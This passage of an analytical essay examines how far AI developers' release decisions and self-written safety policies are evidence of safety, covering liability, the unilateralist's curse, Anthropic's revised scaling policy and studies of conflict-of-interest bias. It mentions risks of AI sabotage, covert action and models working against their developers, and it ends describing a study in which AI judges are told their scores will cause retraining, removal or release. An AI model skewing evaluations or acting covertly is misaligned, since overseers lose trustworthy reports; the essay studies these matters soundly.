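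A higher profit weakens this signal. If the firm gained 90 instead of 10, it would release the model at any credence above 0.5. Outsiders could then learn much less from the release, because the firm would have gone ahead even with serious doubts.

The signal also depends on the firm being able to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of $30,000, because he loses everything he has either way. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on making it safe.

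Even a very rich AI developer could be in this position. Suppose it would gain $1 billion from releasing a model, has assets of $99 billion, and might cause $10 trillion in damage. If it could pay for all the damage, it would need a credence of about 0.9999 that the model is safe before releasing it. Since it can lose only $99 billion, it needs a credence of just 0.99. Its decision to release is therefore compatible with a 1% chance of a disaster that does about a hundred times more damage than it could pay for. If victims could prove only half of their claims for damage below $99 billion, the decision would also be weaker evidence about smaller harms.

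What an evaluator can infer from a product's release also depends on the type of liability the firm faces. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that a negligence rule gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to be careful, because they can escape liability altogether by taking enough care. But under that rule, a firm that expects to meet the legal standard of care may release a product it considers dangerous, since it would not have to pay for the harm.

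Insurance can provide better evidence if the insurer can inspect the product. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a premium of $1 million for $100 million of cover implies that the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at about 1 per cent. Unlike revenue, the premium rises with the danger. But firms that can't pay for the harm they might cause also have less reason to insure against it. If Shavell's man with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. Insurance can even increase the risk when the insurer can't observe how careful the firm is, since the firm then has less to lose by being careless. Shavell (2005) later studied requiring people to hold a minimum amount of assets before engaging in a risky activity. For AI, this requirement would make release stronger evidence of safety, but it would also exclude small developers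 whose products might be safe.

Reputation works much like liability, but mainly for harms that customers notice. A company whose model deletes its clients' files will lose those clients. If the model helps a gang defraud pensioners, the company's other clients may never hear of it, and the gang will keep paying for the model. Continued sales are therefore better evidence that a product serves its buyers than that it is safe for everyone else.

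None of this can help the firm's own safety team. Outsiders learn from the decision to release a model because it reflects what the firm knows about the danger. If the safety team treats the firm's eagerness to release as further evidence of safety, the firm and the team will be relying on each other, and neither will learn anything new about the model.

### When several developers make the same choice

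Products also reach the market through a process of selection. Suppose that five developers each decide whether to release a system that is in fact unsafe, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly clearing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them clears it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

The public faces a 41 per cent chance of an unsafe release even though each developer's test catches 90 per cent of unsafe systems. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this general problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises whenever any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. In the paper's model, all of these people want what is best for everyone and make unbiased, random errors in estimating it, but the person with the most optimistic error decides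 for the whole group. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin. Many others could have released rabbits in Australia but had not, and in 1859 he released a few, thinking they could do little harm.

The curse affects what an evaluator should infer from a release. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of five developers would clear it 90 per cent of the time if it was safe and 10 per cent if it was not. If an evaluator picks one developer in advance and it clears the system, she should put the probability that the system is safe at 90 per cent. If she knows only that at least one of the five cleared it, she should put the probability at about 71 per cent. If she learns that one cleared it and the other four refused, she should lower it to about one in 700.

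A developer that is the only one to judge a system safe has a strong reason to doubt its judgment, but that is also when release is most profitable, because it would have the market to itself. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each party considering a step such as release should ask how good it would look if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one of their examples, a person who alone can take a step should do so whenever she estimates its value to be above zero. If two people could take it, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 times the size of a typical error, and if four could, at least the full size of a typical error. They also suggest that the parties vote on whether to take the step.

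"The Unilateralist's Curse" considers the objection that people acting alone have often done good, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, probably against the judgement of most people who could have done the same. It replies that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too hostile to independent action. A developer could object more simply that its rivals held back because they lacked the computers or the customers. If so, their inaction is little evidence about safety. Developers also build different systems, so the paper's calculation fits best when they face the same choice, such as whether to let anyone download models with a given level of skill in biology.

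These figures depend heavily on whether the developers' tests are independent. If all five developers rely on the same faulty test, they will make the same mistake. The chance of at least one wrong clearance then falls to 10 per cent, but when it happens, all five release the system, and their agreement is worth no more than one opinion. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires evidence that safeguards are independent, such as separate code, data, suppliers and causes of failure, before anyone multiplies their failure probabilities. An evaluator could ask for the same before treating five companies' findings as five pieces of evidence.

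Selection can also mislead a single company. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the option that looks best has probably been overestimated. Suppose a company tests three versions of a model on 1,000 prompts each, and all three have a true rate of ten harmful answers per thousand. The best of the three will typically give only seven or eight in the test, and the company may announce that it has found a safer version. It can correct this error by testing the chosen version again on new prompts. For the same reason, an evaluator who picks out the product with the cleanest record in a crowded market should expect its future record to be somewhat worse.

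### Applicants who know that their product is bad

The unilateralist's curse can occur without bad motives, but evaluators also have to deal with companies that hope to pass a test by luck. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) models this problem with a regulator and a drug company. Only the company knows whether its drug works. It can pay for a trial and sell the drug if it passes.

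In their main example, a trial costs $10 million and passes 5 per cent of useless drugs and 80 per cent of effective ones. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect to make 5 per cent of that, or $5 million, which does not cover the cost of the trial, so it does not apply. If approval brings $1 billion, the expected return rises to $50 million, so the company applies. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of the approved drugs would be useless.

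A bad product is worth submitting whenever

pass rate for bad products × profit > cost of testing.

To deter companies from applying with useless drugs, the regulator must keep the pass rate for those drugs below the cost of testing divided by the profit from approval. If testing costs $10 million and approval brings a profit of $1 billion, the pass rate must be under 1 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, a company with a useless drug would lose $5 million on average by applying.

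Bates and colleagues apply this to simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. If a drug must succeed in two separate trials, a useless one has about a one in 1,600 chance of approval. Testing a useless drug then loses money on average if approval would bring a profit of $10 billion, but makes money at $100 billion. Under a much looser rule, which approves a drug if either of two trials succeeds, testing a useless drug roughly breaks even at $1 billion and has an expected profit of $444 million at $10 billion.

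The model leaves out deterrents to bluffing such as lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs. It also assumes that companies know whether their products work, which they seldom do. Bates and colleagues answer that companies might bring back drugs from a seemingly endless supply of abandoned ones if the rules made it profitable. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes a later model in which the company is unsure about its product and the regulator pays part of the cost of testing it. In the original model, a subsidy would make bluffing cheaper. If the regulator paid half of the $10 million, the tolerable pass rate for bad drugs would fall to 0.5 per cent.

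Bluffing could be even cheaper for AI developers. A developer has already paid to train its model before submitting it for a safety test, so only the added cost of the test can deter it. If the test cost $1 million and release would bring in $1 billion, the test would deter developers from submitting unsafe models only if it passed no more than one in a thousand of them. If a government tested models for free, developers would have nothing to lose by trying, unless failure carried a penalty.

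A penalty for failing can deter companies with useless drugs, as a stricter test can. In the example with a profit of $1 billion, such a company expects to gain $40 million by applying. If it had to forfeit a $43 million deposit on failing, it would expect to lose money. The deposit would matter little to a company with an effective drug, which expects a profit of about $800 million. Bates and colleagues instead propose limiting profit according to the strength of the evidence. If a company spent $10 million on a trial with a 5 per cent false-pass rate, it could earn at most $200 million from a drug that passed, so a company with a useless drug would only expect to break even. Stronger results would raise the cap. The equivalent for AI might be a limit on the number of customers, which the developer could raise by producing better evidence.

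### Why profit and social benefit have opposite effects

This result seems to conflict with the previous section, where a larger social benefit lowered the credence needed for release. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat would let trials pass about a quarter of useless drugs for pancreatic cancer. Bates and colleagues object that Isakov and his coauthors did not consider how companies would respond. At that rate, if a trial cost $10 million, a company would profit on average from testing a drug it knew was useless whenever approval was worth more than $40 million.

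Social benefit affects how sure the evaluator needs to be once a product has passed. Profit affects which products companies submit, and therefore how much a pass should reassure her. Her odds that a product is good after it passes are

(good applicants / bad applicants) × (pass rate for good / pass rate for bad).

Suppose 80 per cent of good products pass the test. The table gives the highest pass rate for bad products at which the evaluator could still be sure enough that a product that passes is good.

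| Odds the evaluator needs | Equal numbers of good and bad applicants | 20 bad applicants for each good one |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 (about 94%) | 5% | 0.25% |
| 4 to 1 (80%) | 20% | 1% |

A larger social benefit might move the evaluator from the first row to the second, where she can tolerate four times as many false passes. But a larger profit might attract enough bad applicants to move her from the left column to the right, where she can tolerate only a twentieth as many. A lucrative cancer drug could do both, and the test would then have to be stricter than if it had done neither, even though patients need the drug more.

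The stricter test may also deter companies that know their drugs are useless. In the $1 billion example, they would stop applying at a pass rate just under 1 per cent, which would also make a pass more convincing. But raising the pass mark on the same test would reject more good products, which does the most harm when the social benefit is large. A test that separates good products from bad more accurately avoids that loss, and a company that expects to earn a billion dollars can afford to pay for one.

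## Benefits and competitors in developers' own release rules

Drug companies must meet a standard set by a regulator, whereas the developers of the most capable AI models mostly write their own. Some of these developers now state how far the benefits of their work, or the conduct of competitors, may count. Anthropic goes furthest. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, dates from September 2023, and the company has since rewritten the policy's central test.

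### From acceptable risk to justified risk

The older test set a limit on risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy used if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, regardless of how useful the model was.

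Version 3.0 replaced this test in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each report to contain a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether and why the company believes benefits justify the risks it has found. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in early December 2026.

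The policy keeps strict requirements, but as recommendations for the whole industry. Under these recommendations, for example, a developer whose model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic treats the recommendations as goals, but says it cannot commit to following them if other developers do not.

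Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and had come to favour competitiveness over safety. Third, one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards that future models would need. RAND, a research institute, had said that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

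The ambiguity of the tests is a poor reason to start weighing benefits. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the cautious response is to act as if it has, as Anthropic says it did. The last reason is stronger, because if no company can build the required safeguards alone, a fixed limit would eventually oblige Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic considered defining the future safeguards so they would be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy, so it kept the demanding standard and stopped promising to meet it alone.

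### When competitors may count

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to the risk from other available systems. Even if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, it may go ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small. Its Risk Report must then compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. The report must also discuss any benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the decision relies heavily on Anthropic's small share of the risk, the board and a separate trust must approve it, as well as executives. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

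An appendix to the policy adds commitments for particular situations. Two of these commitments involve delay and concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
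- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will at least match their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.

Neither commitment applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, or if Anthropic cannot tell how close or how careful its competitors are. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack this information. Doubt about competitors therefore frees it from the duty to delay, whereas doubt in a safety case counts against release because the system is initially assumed to be unsafe. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

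*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for AI research. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of existing models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The commitment about leading the field covers models that Anthropic is about to develop, so the duty to delay could now depend on how much the company knows about its competitors' plans.

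Later that month, Eadicicco reported, Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the company's recent steps as voluntary moves towards legislation he would like to see. A company can evidently hold back more than its release rule requires, but outsiders cannot count on it to do so.

### What the Risk Reports weighed

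Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the new policy. It rated the risk of sabotage by AI models as "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that small groups would use Anthropic's models to make known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research as very low and the risk from novel weapons as low "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

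The benefits weighed in that test came from Anthropic's place among the leading AI companies. The report divides them into three groups. First, Anthropic can direct its models towards especially valuable uses, such as medicine. Second, it can develop safety practices, make them cheap enough for a competitive company, and pass them on to others. Third, it can inform governments and the public about what AI can do, with the credibility of a company that builds widely used models. Examples of these benefits include discounts of 70 to 75 per cent for nonprofit organisations, and software connections to scientific literature that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days.

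The company's income does not appear on this list, but it matters indirectly. Anthropic counts what it can do as a "successful frontier AI company" among the benefits, and staying at the frontier requires enormous spending on computers and staff. Any sale that helps pay for them supports all the benefits on the list, so commercial value can help justify a risk even if no one treats profit as a good in itself.

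The US medical regulator would not accept such an argument from a heart valve maker. The company could not count its research grants, its advice to the government or its good influence on other valve makers. Some of the benefits Anthropic counts are also much harder to measure than a patient's survival. The February report gives no estimate of the benefits' total size, so readers cannot check by how much they exceed the risks.

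The report avoids inflating the benefits in one respect, by counting only what Anthropic adds beyond the industry as a whole. It therefore does not credit the company with every medicine that any developer's AI might discover. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's success may speed up other developers by attracting investment and giving them models to copy. It describes this effect as difficult to analyse and leaves it as a caveat to the finding that risks are low.

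Because those risks were low, little depended on the benefits in February. Anthropic said that this part of the report "may become more load-bearing" if risks rose.

### A higher rating and the same conclusion

Six months later, in August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) replaced the sabotage category with "misalignment in high-stakes settings". It argued from eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its risk rating to "low". It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2, its strongest internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

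The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains the change in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review of the August document. Anthropic thought its main claims supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Mowshowitz agreed with the higher rating and doubted several of the claims. He was not convinced that Anthropic would notice a model behaving dangerously, because only a retrospective review had revealed that models had unintended internet access during one evaluation.

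The August report also revised Anthropic's February verdict. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. The February report had listed such filters among the protections in place. A cost-benefit test is only as reliable as its estimate of risk, and part of the February estimate relied on a safeguard that was missing from a large body of traffic.

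Anthropic again concluded that its work passed the test. According to Mowshowitz, the benefits it cited this time included delaying and restricting the release of a model with strong hacking abilities, supporting safety laws, refusing to allow some military and surveillance uses, and publishing information about risks. He gave several of these some credit, but added that the company "cannot be objective about this".

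Anthropic told Axios that it had no plans to release Model 2, but the company uses it heavily for coding and for generating data. Because outsiders cannot use the model, no hospital or charity benefits from it directly. Any justification for its risks would have to rest mostly on what it does for Anthropic, and on what Anthropic then does for the world.

### Whether the determination constrains anyone

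A rule constrains a company if some possible finding would make the company stop. Under a fixed limit, the company must stop if the risk is high enough. Under a cost-benefit test, the risk must also exceed the benefit before the company has to stop. But some of the benefits Anthropic lists grow with the risk, because safety research and advice to governments are worth more when the industry is more dangerous.

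Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe across the industry is 2 per cent, and would be a tenth higher without Anthropic's safety work. That work then lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points. If the company's models add 0.1 points, it passes, because its work prevents more risk than its models add. If the industry's risk rises to 20 per cent and the work still prevents the same proportion, the reduction grows to 2 points. Anthropic's models could then add 1.9 points, nineteen times as much as before, and the company would still pass. Under a fixed limit of 0.5 points, it would fail.

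The result depends on safety work keeping its proportional effect as AI becomes more dangerous. If it does not, the test could fail. But the example shows why a finding that relies more on benefits as risks rise may never go against release, even if everyone who makes it is honest.

The test also makes the wrong comparison when the decision is about one model, because it weighs Anthropic's risks against the benefits of being a frontier company at all. Most release decisions do not threaten that position. A company that delays a model for three months to improve its safeguards will usually still be a frontier company afterwards. As with the choice to test first, the only benefits that belong in the calculation are those lost through the delay.

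While risks are still low, a developer could make the determination stricter by estimating its benefits and stating how much risk would outweigh them. February was a good time to do this because no release depended on the answer. Anthropic could still revise the figure later, but it would have to explain why its work had become more valuable at the same time as its models became more dangerous.

Publishing the determination is somewhat useful even without such a figure, because employees, reviewers and critics can see which benefits the company relied on and dispute them, as Mowshowitz did. They could not do this if the company weighed the same benefits privately when setting a supposedly absolute limit.

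### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves competitors out of its ordinary test. If a model reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before deploying it. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, a reason that does not depend on the model's commercial value.

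A separate clause of the framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

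The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was less specific. It warned that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that the company's own adoption might depend on whether others did. This makes sense for safeguards against theft, because better security at Google DeepMind protects the public less if spies can easily steal an equally capable model from a competitor. The framework did not specify how many competitors had to fall short, or by how much, before the company could relax its own safeguards.

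All three companies therefore leave themselves some room to respond to careless competitors. OpenAI's clause is the narrowest because it applies only after a competitor's release and keeps a minimum standard relative to that competitor. Anthropic requires more explanation and higher-level approval, but its marginal risk argument has no such minimum.

### Two developers who cite each other

The marginal risk argument can be correct for each developer and still mislead everyone. Suppose companies A and B have similar models, and a terrorist group could use either one to plan an attack. Once one model is available, the other adds little risk, because the group needs only one.

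| Models released | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| A's only | 10% |
| B's only | 10% |
| Both | 11% |

After both releases, A can truthfully say that its model adds only one percentage point to the risk, since withdrawing it would lower the chance from 11 to 10 per cent. B can say the same. Together they account for only two of the eleven points the public faces. Neither company takes responsibility for the other nine, although they could remove them by withdrawing both models.

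The first company to release its model raises the chance from zero to 10 per cent, so it cannot use the argument if it compares its model only with those already available. It can if it is allowed to compare its model with one it expects the other company to release. Each company may then release because it expects the other to. Both forecasts would turn out to be right, but they might have been wrong if the companies had not acted on them.

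A competitor's existing model is a sounder baseline than an expected one, particularly if anyone can download it and nobody can withdraw it. The case for using it as a baseline is weaker when the competitor still runs the model on its own computers, because the competitor could withdraw it or improve the safeguards. If a developer relaxes its own safeguards in response, it also makes the competitor less likely to improve theirs.

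OpenAI's condition that its safeguards remain better than the offender's would prevent a mutual decline if every developer adopted it, because none could let its safeguards fall below another's. But one developer that follows no such rule can lead the rest to weaken theirs. Suppose every company blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests until a newcomer blocks only 60 per cent. The others could each drop to 61 per cent and still be more protective than the newcomer. The requirement not to meaningfully increase overall risk might stop them, but each would judge the effect of its own change, which might look small.

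The February Risk Report defines absolute risk across the industry as the risk there would be if all developers had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. In the example, that is 11 per cent for both A and B, whatever either says about the other. Anthropic's reports assess both this absolute risk and the marginal risk. If a company reports only that its model adds one percentage point, readers may mistake an 11 per cent risk for a 1 per cent risk.

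Marginal risk is still relevant to the release decision. If A cannot persuade B to withdraw, keeping its own model in-house will lower the chance of a catastrophe by only one point, and A may reasonably ask what the world would lose in return. B's existence limits how much A's choice can reduce the risk, but it does not make A's model any safer.

### What a lone pause would achieve

The best defence of Anthropic's change is that a careful company may do harm by stopping alone. According to the policy, if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

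A simple calculation shows the strength of this defence and the assumptions behind it. Suppose that a careful and a careless company are equally likely to be the first to build a very powerful system. The chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent if the careful company is first and 15 per cent if the careless one is, so the overall chance is 10 per cent. If the careful company drops out, the chance rises to 15 per cent. On these assumptions, the careful company should stay in the race, even though its own system might cause a catastrophe.

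But the figures hold only if competition does not make either company less careful. If competition raises both risks by half, to 7.5 and 22.5 per cent, the overall chance with two companies is 15 per cent, and the world is no better off if the careful company stays. If competition doubles the risks, the overall chance is 20 per cent, and the world would be better off if the careful company left.

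Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. Amodei concedes that a company at the front can influence others more but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's lead has greatly affected how hard OpenAI pushes. The February Risk Report says it is not obvious whether faster progress raises or lowers the overall risk. Speed leaves less time for research and regulation, but it may help democracies stay ahead of authoritarian states.

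Amodei's main argument is that a responsible leader starts a "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits to let companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If he is right, this also weakens the case against pausing, since competitors might copy a pause too. They would have less reason to copy it if they lost customers by doing so, and recruits who admire a safety practice may not admire a company that has stopped building models. Still, a company that counts its good example as a benefit when it releases a model should also count it when it considers holding one back.

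Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That condition concerns only safety and is closer to the old policy than to the new one.

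Developers can choose many shorter delays between halting and releasing at full speed. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI stopped its training runs for two weeks after a serious failure and did not lose to China. This suggests that a leading developer can stop for a while without giving up its position, though two weeks is too short to show what a year would do. A company's argument for staying at the frontier is therefore weakest against a brief delay.

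### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Critics of version 3.0 object that Anthropic gave up its commitment when it was about to become hard to keep. People inside and outside the company had relied on the old policy as a promise to stop if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. Such a promise matters most when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest motive to rewrite it.

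Anthropic's defenders reply that the promise was never so firm. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay in favour of the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The essay concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. Anthropic also made the change openly, before its models reached the levels that would have triggered the hardest requirements, so it is more accurate to say that it withdrew a commitment than that it secretly violated one. That distinction does little for anyone who joined the company, or argued against regulating it, because they believed the commitment would last.

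In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI leaves open whether the change will do more good than harm, because that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. GovAI agrees with Anthropic that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also values the new Risk Reports, though they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate measures to compensate. If they do, Anthropic's competitors will become less careful, and Anthropic's own marginal risk will look smaller.

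Mowshowitz complains more generally that AI companies alter their thresholds when a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that a company must sometimes relax a rule, because otherwise it would never dare to adopt a strict one. But he wants companies to have much stronger justification for changes made in response to a pending event, and to accept some disadvantage even when they have come to think a rule is foolish.

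The threshold for automated AI research is a useful test of this complaint. In July 2026 Anthropic made it harder to reach by clarifying that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Four months later the company announced that it had met the threshold. It relied on a forecast, though it could have waited for a model that plainly qualified. Whatever its reasons for the revision, Anthropic did not use it to avoid the finding.

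Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted much of this in January 2025. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*, he argued that developers would probably not be able to show that their most powerful systems carried a very low risk of existential catastrophe. By a high-assurance safety case he meant a thorough argument that the risk from a company, over its whole lifetime, would be a small fraction of 1 per cent. He thought a few years would be too short to secure models against hostile states, or to rule out models secretly working against their developers. He also expected that companies that failed to make such a case would mostly carry on because of competition.

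Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0, thirteen months later, fits this forecast closely, as the company cited the same difficulty with security and the same pressure from competitors. The forecast is not yet fully tested, since it concerns systems more powerful than those Anthropic had when it changed the policy. The pause of November 2026 also suggests that competitive pressure does not always prevail. But the consequence of failing to make a strong safety case has already changed. Under version 2.2, a company that could not show that its risks were acceptable was supposed to stop unless it first revised the policy, whereas under version 3.4 it may continue if it explains why the benefits are worth the risks.

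## Evidence that business incentives distort safety judgements

A developer that writes its own release rules usually also judges whether its models satisfy them. Clifford's shipowner is invented, so he cannot show how much a financial interest sways real professionals' judgement. Researchers can measure this by giving people the same evidence and changing only whom they work for. Accident inquiries cannot isolate the effect as cleanly, but they show at what points pressure affects a large organisation's decisions.

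### People who work for one side

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms to judge five cases in which a company's accounts stretched the rules. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved the accounts 29 per cent of the time, and the investor's auditors 21 per cent. This is a modest effect, a little over a third of a standard deviation. But no money depended on the answers, and the auditors had good reason to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen, a firm that closed after it was convicted of obstructing justice.

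In a second experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four. A buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a fictional company, each with an adviser. Each adviser also gave the experimenters a valuation that the clients would never see, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had chosen. Even so, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

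Moore and his coauthors had expected money to make this bias worse. Some advisers received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the chance of future business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations, and advisers on a flat fee were biased too. With only 56 advisers spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate effect. But in a third experiment, every adviser received a flat fee, and there was again a gap of about $5 million between the two sides.

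An AI company could therefore stop paying its safety staff launch bonuses and still get biased findings, if those staff spend most of their time helping product teams prepare launches. It also couldn't rely on them to notice the bias. The buyers' advisers thought that their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third experiment, 57 per cent of advisers bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25 per cent were right.

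*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes another experiment, which is closer to safety assessment because it involved estimates of danger. Researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to read the same case files and score offenders on two standard risk scales. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution's experts tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which, if scores follow a bell curve, puts the average prosecution expert above about 80 per cent of the defence experts.

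In a real trial, lawyers can choose experts who already agree with them. In this study, the researchers chose each expert's side, so lawyers' selection cannot explain the gap between the two sides' experts. The experts also used established scales, so a standard scoring method did not remove the bias.

These experiments are good evidence that taking a side changes people's judgement, but weaker evidence about how much it would change the judgement of someone who works on the same product for years, with a career at stake. A field experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, which a later section describes, comes closer to that situation.

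### Manufacturers who pay for trials

Medicine has the most evidence on the link between money and research findings. The 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers on drug and device trials. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

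Manufacturer-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked. If 50 out of 100 independent trials favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter after the data are collected, when someone decides how to describe them.

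The reviewers found much less evidence about safety. Only four papers compared findings about harm, and their combined estimate was too uncertain to be useful. It was compatible with sponsored trials reporting favourable findings on harm anywhere from about a third less often than other trials to almost three times as often. The review therefore does not prove that sponsors hide dangers.

Cochrane's reviewers also found that sponsored trials did as well as others on most of the usual checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. They concluded that sponsorship leads to favourable results through biases that those checks do not detect. A company might compare its drug with a weak rival, for example. A less troubling explanation is that companies pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, and these drugs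 would succeed more often even in fair tests.

A reviewer of an AI safety case could face the same difficulty. She might confirm that the developer ran every test in it competently, without learning which other tests the developer considered and rejected. The person in Kelly's example, who investigates further only when the evidence is unwelcome, would also pass such a check.

More recent figures suggest that some outside funding may make results less favourable to the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among 409 prominent trials, the results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of those funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. They also favoured the sponsor in 93 per cent of trials where only industry employees analysed the data and 87 per cent of the rest, but that difference could be due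 to chance. All the trials had some industry funding, so they don't show what fully independent researchers would have found.

### AI judges under pressure

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers in safety tests. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether commercial pressure can affect these judges even though they have no salary or shares. Three models that anyone can download each judged the same 1,520 answers four times, once with a neutral prompt and once with each of three notes about consequences. One note said that low scores would lead to the tested model being retrained, another that low scores would lead to its permanent removal, and the third that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

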